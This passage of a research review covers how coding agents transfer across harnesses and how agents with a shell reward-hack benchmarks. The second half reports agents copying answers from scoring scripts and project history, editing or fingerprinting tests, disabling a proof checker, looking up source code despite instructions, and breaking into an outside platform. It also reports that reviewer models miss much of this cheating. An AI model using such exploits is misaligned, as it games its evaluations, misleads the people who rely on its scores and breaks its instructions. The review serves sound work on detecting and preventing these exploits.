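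The reward was the share of requested checks that an attempt passed, or zero if the attempt broke any tested existing feature. As in SETA, partial credit matters most on hard tasks. If a model solves a task 5 percent of the time, all eight attempts in a group have the same pass-or-fail result with probability 0.05⁸ + 0.95⁸, or about 66 percent.

| Benchmark | Test harness | Before training | After training |
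|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | mini-SWE-agent | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE (new features) | mini-SWE-agent | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | mini-SWE-agent | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | mini-SWE-agent | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminus 2 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| SWE-Marathon (large projects) | Claude Code | 5.0% | 25.0% |

Only the last two rows show results from an unfamiliar harness. On SWE-Marathon, the model solved five of 20 tasks, up from one, an increase too small to rule out chance. The gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is statistically significant, but the earlier score comes from another organisation's runs, so some of the difference may come from the test set-up. No benchmark was run in both a familiar and an unfamiliar harness, so we can't tell how much the change of harness reduced the gain.

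The researchers also read pairs of trajectories from before and after training. In one task with 20 requirements, the original model built almost the whole feature but put two functions in the wrong place, and passed 121 of 137 tests. The trained model put them where the task required and passed all 137. In another task, the trained model had to write a decompression program without a reference program to test it against, so it first wrote a compressor to produce test data.

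These habits would be useful in any harness, which could explain the transfer. But the researchers chose pairs in which the original model failed and the trained one succeeded, and they didn't measure how often either model checked its work across all tasks.

### Training the model and its tools together

A developer who controls the harness may not need a model that works in every other one. Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, introduced HarnessAdapt-RL, which changes the harness while the model learns. It started with Qwen3.5-9B in mini-SWE-agent and worked in rounds:

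1. The 9B model attempts software tasks. A second model writes hints that explain a suitable repair strategy without giving the code.
2. GPT-5.6 Sol reads the trajectories, looks for recurring problems and proposes new tools or automatic messages.
3. The 9B model attempts the same tasks with and without the proposed changes. The changes stay only if they raise the success rate or the share of attempts usable for training, and lower neither.
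4. The 9B model trains on new attempts with the tools that remain.

The first additions limited search output and made edits without shell commands, much like the tools SWE-agent's designers wrote by hand. Later in training, the model tested its repairs less often, even though it had a testing tool and reminders. GPT-5.6 Sol changed the tool that prepares the final patch so that it runs related tests automatically.

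The researchers removed the hints for the final tests and ran the trained models with and without the new tools. The control received the same kind of hints but trained with only the original harness. SWE-bench Multilingual covers several programming languages:

| Training | Tools in the test | SWE-bench Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness, no hints | Original | 47.8% | 24.7% | 33.3% |
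| Original harness, hints | Original | 52.2% | 28.0% | 34.6% |
| Original harness, hints | New | 54.2% | 33.3% | 36.9% |
| HarnessAdapt-RL | Original | 52.8% | 29.6% | 35.0% |
| HarnessAdapt-RL | New | 57.6% | 37.3% | 39.7% |

The HarnessAdapt-RL model scored 4.7 to 7.7 points lower without the new tools. In the original harness, it was at most 1.6 points better than the control. Training with the new tools seems mainly to have taught the model to use them. In the formula s(m, h) = a(m) + b(h) + c(m, h), it raised c, the fit between model and harness, much more than a, the model's general ability. The score of 57.6 percent therefore applies to the model with these tools, and someone who runs it in plain bash can expect about 53 percent.

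The finished tools were reusable. A new copy of Qwen3.5-9B that trained with them from the start scored within one point of HarnessAdapt-RL on all three benchmarks. But Tang and colleagues trained each version only once and used only one size of model, so they can't say whether a stronger model would need such tools.

### Knowing the task and knowing the interface

The conflicting results on transfer make more sense if a model can know how to solve a task without being able to do so through a given interface. Lee, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What vs. Learning How*, tested this idea on multi-turn function-calling tasks from BFCL. The model could write the same calls in its built-in tool format, as JSON or as Python. Qwen3-4B learned by imitation from a larger model, using one format or all three:

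| Format in training | Tested in built-in format | Tested in JSON | Tested in Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 33.5% | 28.2% |
| Built-in | 53.8% | 0.1% | 14.2% |
| JSON | 23.4% | 47.7% | 30.7% |
| Python | 31.5% | 33.8% | 47.7% |
| All three | 60.2% | 50.2% | 49.1% |

Every column used the same functions and tasks, so the fall from 33.5 to 0.1 percent is a clear case of format overfitting.

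Lee and colleagues used a method they call harness rehearsal to test whether such a model has lost its knowledge of the task. The instructions tell the model exactly which calls to make, so it practises the format without having to solve anything. In one exercise, it lists a folder and creates a file named after the first visible entry. A model that learned the tasks only in JSON and Python solved 8.5 percent of the tasks in the built-in format. A model that only rehearsed the built-in format solved 32.5 percent. A model given both kinds of training solved 58.8 percent, almost as many as after ordinary training in all three formats. It had learned the tasks in JSON and Python but couldn't apply that knowledge in the built-in format until it practised that format.

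Reinforcement learning did much less damage than imitation. On tasks with simulated medical records, training in one harness raised Qwen3-4B's score in that harness from 36.1 to 59.8 percent. Its scores in three other harnesses also rose, by less than one point in two of them and by seven points in the third. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning is more robust than imitation, but their imitation training also taught the model to predict the harness's outputs, while reinforcement learning trained it only on the text it wrote. This difference may explain some of the damage from imitation.

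#### Model size and data

Kimi K2.7 Code could already solve two thirds of Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Terminus 2 before its extra training, so it had little to learn about that interface, and better habits could raise its score immediately. A small model may lack that familiarity. The 30-billion-parameter Nemotron, for example, called tools it didn't have. But small models can also improve in harnesses they weren't trained in. The 4-billion-parameter model of Bai and colleagues gained 12.8 points in Claude Code after training in 18 other harnesses.

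The amount and type of training data may therefore matter more than model size. Bai and colleagues collected new attempts at thousands of tasks throughout training, while Le and colleagues reused old attempts, most of them failures, at 183 tasks. Repeating Le and colleagues' experiment with new attempts, more tasks and partial credit would show whether the gains were small because of the data or because of a real limit on transfer.

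#### Which part of the interface changes

An "unseen harness" may rename a familiar tool, shorten the history differently, or lack a tool that ran tests automatically. The format results suggest that a model can relearn how to write calls with a little practice. Losing a helpful tool is a different problem, because the model then has to do the tool's work itself without a reminder.

Researchers could train a model in the basic harness, then replace one of Bai and colleagues' five components at a time and measure how far the model's score falls. If changes to the tool interface caused most of the drop, brief practice might be enough to move a model to a new harness. If changes to the workflow or the history caused most of it, the model would need practice on whole tasks under those conditions.

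## Reward hacking when agents have a shell

An agent with a shell can do a task in ways that nobody planned, or get the score without doing the task. Mak and colleagues report in *Is Bash All You Need?* that both happened on TheAgentCompany, the simulated software company on which they compared five interfaces. Some agents with a shell found the benchmark's scoring scripts in its public repository and extracted the answers. Others read the files behind the simulated coworkers instead of messaging the coworkers. The researchers noticed this during development, so they blocked access to the repository and encrypted the coworkers' information before the published runs.

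In those corrected runs, agents scored 24.6 points higher with bash alone than with predefined tools. Mak and colleagues don't give scores from before the correction or say how many agents took shortcuts, so the size of the error they avoided is unknown. The predefined tools reach only the company's services and the agent's own files, so agents without a shell probably couldn't get to either source of answers. Shortcuts would therefore have raised scores only for the interfaces with a shell.

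Suppose that agents with bash had copied the answers to a share q of the tasks and received full credit, and that they would have averaged a score of m on those tasks by honest work. Their overall score would have risen by

q(1 − m).

The two models averaged about 0.68 with bash alone. If they had copied on a fifth of the tasks and those tasks were of average difficulty, the score would have risen by 6.4 points and bash's lead would have grown from about 25 points to 31. If they had copied only on tasks they would otherwise have failed completely, the lead would have grown to about 45 points. Copying would also have made bash look more efficient, because copying an answer takes fewer tokens than working it out. It would have had less effect on comparisons among the three interfaces with a shell, since agents could take the same shortcuts with all of them.

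The correction covers only the two shortcuts that the researchers noticed. Any others would still inflate the shell's lead.

### Kinds of shortcut

The simplest shortcut is to copy an answer that the agent can read. SWE-bench tasks, for example, come from public projects, and a project's recorded history can contain the fix if the designers leave later versions in the container. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes IQuest-Coder-V1, a model with a reported SWE-bench score of 81.4 percent that got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the history. Without copying, it would have scored about 61 percent if it had failed all of those tasks, and higher if it had solved some of them.

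Reading an answer isn't always obviously cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) includes a task in which the agent had to find certain entries in a 50 MB log. OpenAI's o3 found an index that already listed them, meant for the grading program, and copied the entries from it. The instructions didn't mention the index. In ordinary work, looking for an existing index before searching a large log would be sensible. The copied answer was correct, but it didn't show whether o3 could analyse the log.

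A second weakness is that the agent may be able to edit the tests and so change what counts as success. Protecting the test files isn't always enough, because the verifier may still run in the agent's container, load the agent's code or rely on a result that this code can influence. An agent that can read the tests but not change them can also write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, but would fail on any other input.

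### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

It is hard to tell from a passing score whether the agent solved the task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tasks that an agent cannot pass honestly. It used Claude Sonnet 4 to change the tests of 349 SWE-bench Verified tasks so that they contradicted the task descriptions. In one version, a single test expects a wrong value, such as 5 when the description implies that f(2) is 4. In the other, two tests require different results for the same input. The agent's instructions are to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if the two conflict, so any agent that passes has broken the instructions.

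When GPT-5 could read and write the test files, it passed 76 percent of the tasks whose tests contained one wrong value and 54 percent of those with contradictory tests. None of these tasks could be solved honestly, so the figures don't measure how often GPT-5 cheats on ordinary tasks.

Zhong and colleagues then varied agents' access to the tests. When they hid the tests, cheating fell to nearly zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks. It also prevented agents from passing by editing the tests, because the harness put the original tests back before scoring.

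Read-only access helped most with models that cheat mainly by editing tests. On the contradictory tasks, editing tests accounted for more than 79 percent of cheating by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including programs that recognise the tests, and read-only files don't prevent those.

The drop in scores from hiding tests has at least two possible causes. An honest agent loses information that it may need to pass the overly specific tests in SWE-bench. Agents also lose the chance to cheat on the original tasks. Zhong and colleagues read some of the passing attempts that a monitoring model had flagged on those tasks, and most were attempts to cheat. Part of the drop may therefore be a correction of inflated scores.

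#### Does a shell increase cheating?

The experiment also compared two harnesses on the SWE-bench tasks. One offered only bash, in a loop like mini-SWE-agent's, and the other added Python, a text editor and a tool for thinking. With the larger set of tools, agents solved more of the original tasks but also cheated more on the impossible ones. Zhong and colleagues suspect that developers train models mostly with such tools, and that this makes the models more inclined to cheat when they have them. Both harnesses included a shell, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of adding one.

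A second set of 103 programming problems gives better evidence on that question. In its simpler harness, the model has no tools and only submits code and sees which tests failed. Most models cheated more in the harness with bash and other tools, even when they solved fewer of the original problems there. The main exception was o3. The harness with bash also adds other tools and has a different limit on turns, so the shell may not be the cause of the extra cheating.

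Models without any tools could still cheat, and the wording of the prompt had a large effect. GPT-5 cheated on 92 percent of the contradictory programming problems with a loose prompt, but on only 1 percent with a prompt that told it to stop and explain any flawed test. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, a similar change lowered the rate only from 66 to 54 percent.

### How common are exploits?

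A task can be exploitable without any agent exploiting it, so audits of benchmarks and studies of agents give different figures.

*What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) cites an audit of five public terminal-agent benchmarks in which more than 15 percent of tasks were exploitable. Bercovich reviews tasks for Terminal-Bench and took part in the audit. The resulting dataset, Terminal Wrench, contains 331 exploitable environments. If these are all the exploitable tasks the audit found, it covered at most about 2,200 tasks.

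Wang and colleagues audited whole benchmarks with BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to study how a benchmark computes its scores, look for eight known types of flaw and build a working exploit. The exploit has to run through the benchmark's official software and may use only the information and actions that a tested model would have. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks, which together contain more than 8,600 tasks. It got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving a task, including on SWE-bench Verified and an 89-task version of Terminal-Bench.

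The audits may have reached such different figures, 15 percent of tasks and nearly all of them, because they looked for different things. One flaw in the software that scores every task can expose a whole benchmark, even if each task is sound. BenchJack also searched specifically for exploits, so its results show that the benchmarks can be cheated, but they don't show that any model on a leaderboard cheated.

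In *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026), annotators reviewed 456 agent trajectories and found reward hacking in 314 of them, or 69 percent. This is not an estimate of how often agents cheat, because the researchers selected the trajectories from more than 31,000 public runs, included deliberately provoked exploits and counted failed attempts.

Of the 314 positive cases, 252 come from checks of proposed tasks for Terminal-Bench 3.0, whose review process includes runs by an agent that tries to cheat. The researchers labelled 73 of the 31,482 runs from two other benchmarks and found reward hacking in 62. These labels are weak evidence about the other 31,409 runs.

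Agents usually did some legitimate work before trying to cheat. The median first attempt at an exploit came 60 percent of the way through a run, and the median first success came at 76 percent. A tester who reads only the start of a trajectory would therefore miss most exploits.

Thaman measured how often 13 models used exploits on tasks that had honest solutions. The models, which are now old, had a shell and Python but no network access. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 never used an exploit on the standard tasks, while o3 did in 11.8 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9 percent. Thaman then made the honest work harder and left the shortcuts unchanged. The rate for o3 rose to 19.6 percent and the rate for Sonnet 4.5 to 1.8 percent. The increase for Sonnet could be due to chance, but no model's rate fell. A low rate on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on harder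 ones.

### What the remedies cost

Some protections barely hinder agents that work honestly. Thaman restricted file access, protected the scoring system, checked intermediate steps and randomized intermediate results. Across all models, exploits fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent of cases, while task success hardly changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. Success may have held steady because agents did the work honestly once the shortcuts were gone. Many of the exploits may also have been failing already, because a hidden program outside the container recalculated the results.

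Zheng and colleagues estimated how effective each protective measure would be by itself. They took 178 tasks with known exploits, grouped the weaknesses into seven categories and checked which exploits each measure would have made impossible. The last column of the table shows the loss of realism from each measure.

| Measure | Exposed tasks that it protects | What an honest agent loses |
|---|---|---|
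| Verifier in a separate container | 82–95% in four categories | Nothing while it works |
| Verifier's files hidden until scoring | Most of those where the agent could read protected information | Tests that might clarify the task |
| Agent without administrator rights | About half in two categories | Some ways to install and configure software |
| Read-only task files | About a third of those where the agent could change protected files | The ability to change those files |
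| No network access | 2% | Documentation, downloads and online services |

#### A separate container for the verifier

In Terminal-Bench 3.0, the agent and the verifier run in separate containers, so the agent can't edit the tests or interfere with the program that runs them. When an attempt ends, the harness downloads the files the task requires, saves them and uploads them to the verifier's container. The team can also use the saved files to rescore old attempts after correcting a verifier.

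The agent keeps its full shell, so the burden falls mainly on the designers, who have to decide in advance which files contain the result. If the result is a database or a virtual machine, someone has to save it as a file first.

The alternative is to repair flaws one at a time, which worked poorly where the agent and the verifier shared an environment. Wang and colleagues had a second agent patch each benchmark against BenchJack's exploit, then ran BenchJack again. The patches stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack soon found new ones for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. On four benchmarks that better separated the agent from the verifier, three rounds of repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100 percent to under 10 percent, and to zero on two of them.

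Separation doesn't stop everything. Zheng and colleagues describe two exploits on Terminal-Bench 3.0 tasks that a separate verifier accepted:

- In a task that required a mathematical proof, the submitted files contained a setting that switched off part of the proof checker.
- In a task that required matching customer records, the agent downloaded the correct answers from a public repository and submitted them in the required format.

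Designers could prevent the first exploit by having the verifier use its own settings. The second is harder to detect because the submitted file is correct. Another agent solved the same task honestly and got the same score, and a verifier that checks only the final file can't distinguish the honest solution from the exploit.

#### Blocking the network

The figure for network access is only 2 percent because most of the answers and tests that agents exploited in that collection were in the container, so it doesn't show that blocking network access achieves little on other tasks. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger problem on tasks whose answers are online. Agents receive a compiled program and its documentation, and must write source code for an equivalent program. Many of the 200 programs, such as the database SQLite, are well known and have public source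 code.

The standard version of the benchmark has no internet access. In one experiment, the researchers gave four models internet access and told them that cheating was forbidden. Nine language-model judges examined each trajectory. A majority of judges flagged cheating on 36 percent of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, 20 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and 1 percent for GPT-5 mini. In most flagged cases, the agent had looked up the source code.

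Terminal-Bench 3.0 leaves the network open because its team wants to test agents with all of their usual tools. The team tells agents not to search for solutions to the specific task and calls this instruction surprisingly effective, but gives no figures. Such an instruction may be enough when a solution is hard to find, but too weak when searching for a program's name immediately finds it. The customer-record exploit shows that an open network is a risk for Terminal-Bench too.

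Blocking all internet access makes some realistic work impossible. An agent can't download a missing library or consult an online manual, and in the chemistry example from Cheng and colleagues, it couldn't have installed the program it needed. Mak and colleagues blocked only TheAgentCompany's repository. This barely hinders an agent that isn't looking for the answers, but it works only if the designers know where the answers are, and someone may publish a copy elsewhere.

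A block can also fail. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into an outside platform, apparently mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

#### Cleaning the container

Designers can remove reference answers, grading data and later versions of a project before the agent starts. The task stays just as realistic if they remove only what a real worker would not have. A developer fixing a bug can read the project's past changes but not the future fix, so SWE-bench containers should keep the earlier history and drop the rest. Similarly, if an environment simulates colleagues, the agent should not be able to open the file that contains their replies, because a real employee can't read in advance what a colleague will say.

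Cleaning is easy to get wrong because building a program leaves traces in many places. For *ProgramBench*, Yang and colleagues build each program in one container and copy only the finished program, its documentation and any files needed for testing into a new one. They let the agent run the program but not read its contents, since the agent could otherwise try to reconstruct the source code from them.

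#### Fewer permissions or fewer tools

Bercovich prefers to give agents unrestricted access to the container. He argues that limits make a task harder in an uninteresting way, because the agents spend their time working around permissions instead of solving the problem.

He thinks a benchmark that gives agents this freedom must still resist cheating, even if the models it tests happen to behave well. Designers should keep the tests out of the container until the agent has finished, check its work against a fresh copy of any supplied code and, before publishing a task, run an agent that has been told to cheat on it.

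The estimates by Zheng and colleagues mostly support this position. Taking away administrator rights protected about half of the exposed tasks in two categories, while a separate verifier protected more tasks in more categories without changing the agent's permissions. But a separate verifier can't protect information that the agent needs to access while working. If an agent has to search a mailbox that also contains the answer, the designers must either restrict access or move the answer.

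Replacing the shell with a short list of tools would prevent more shortcuts, but it would also reduce realism the most, because it would rule out tasks like Terminal-Bench's Raman fitting.

A less disruptive option is to let agents give up on a task by reporting that it needs a person's attention. When Zhong and colleagues tried this, GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory tasks fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, with a relatively small loss in performance on the original tasks. Claude Opus 4.1's cheating rate changed much less.

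#### Reviewing trajectories

Reviewing trajectories after a run doesn't restrict the agent, but language models aren't reliable reviewers. Zhong and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 to identify cheating among successful attempts. The two models caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on the short programming problems but only 42 to 65 percent on the SWE-bench tasks. In one case the reviewer missed, the agent had presented its violation as a way to keep older software working.

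In the *ProgramBench* experiment, the nine judges disagreed on 40 to 57 percent of tasks for the three models that cheated most, so the reported cheating rates are uncertain. Yang and colleagues concluded that blocking the network was safer than trying to detect cheating.

Zheng and colleagues got even worse results with a model that was given only the task, the trajectory and the final score. It classified about 36 percent of 40 trajectories correctly, which is worse than guessing. The sample is small and includes difficult cases, but errors are also to be expected because a trajectory that shows an agent changing a file may not show whether the verifier ever used that file.

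BenchShield adds records from the software that runs the benchmark, such as which files reached the verifier and where the score came from. Its developers tested it on 144 runs, some clean and some with known exploits. It reached a verdict on 126, was right on 96 percent of them, and never certified a run with an exploit as clean. The full check costs $5 to $10 per run, and designers first have to convert their tasks to a particular format. For a benchmark with hundreds of tasks and several attempts at each, it might make sense to check only the runs that decide a ranking.

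### Scoring flaws without a shell

Benchmarks without a shell have scoring flaws too. BenchJack got near-perfect scores on WebArena, where agents use websites, by exploiting answers that the agent could reach and checks that accepted loosely matching text. It also got near-perfect scores on OSWorld, where agents operate a desktop computer, because the scoring program relied on data that the agent could change. OSWorld is a less clear example of a benchmark without a shell, because an agent with a desktop can often open a terminal.

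Function-calling benchmarks can give wrong scores even when the agent isn't trying to exploit them. If the right response to a τ-bench customer is to refuse the request, the expected database is unchanged, so an agent that does nothing gets full marks unless the task also requires it to report particular information. τ-bench also doesn't detect when an agent skips a confirmation, and BFCL can mark correct calls as wrong.

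These flaws are easier to find than those in a shell benchmark. A developer can list every τ-bench tool that changes the database and run an agent that does nothing to see which tasks it passes. An agent with a shell can do too many things to list, and so can an agent with a predefined tool that can run code, like the one on ServiceNow.

None of these audits compares a shell with a tool catalogue on the same tasks. TheAgentCompany would suit this comparison because Mak and colleagues have already built both interfaces for it. Researchers could run BenchJack once through each interface and count how many of its exploits depend on the shell.
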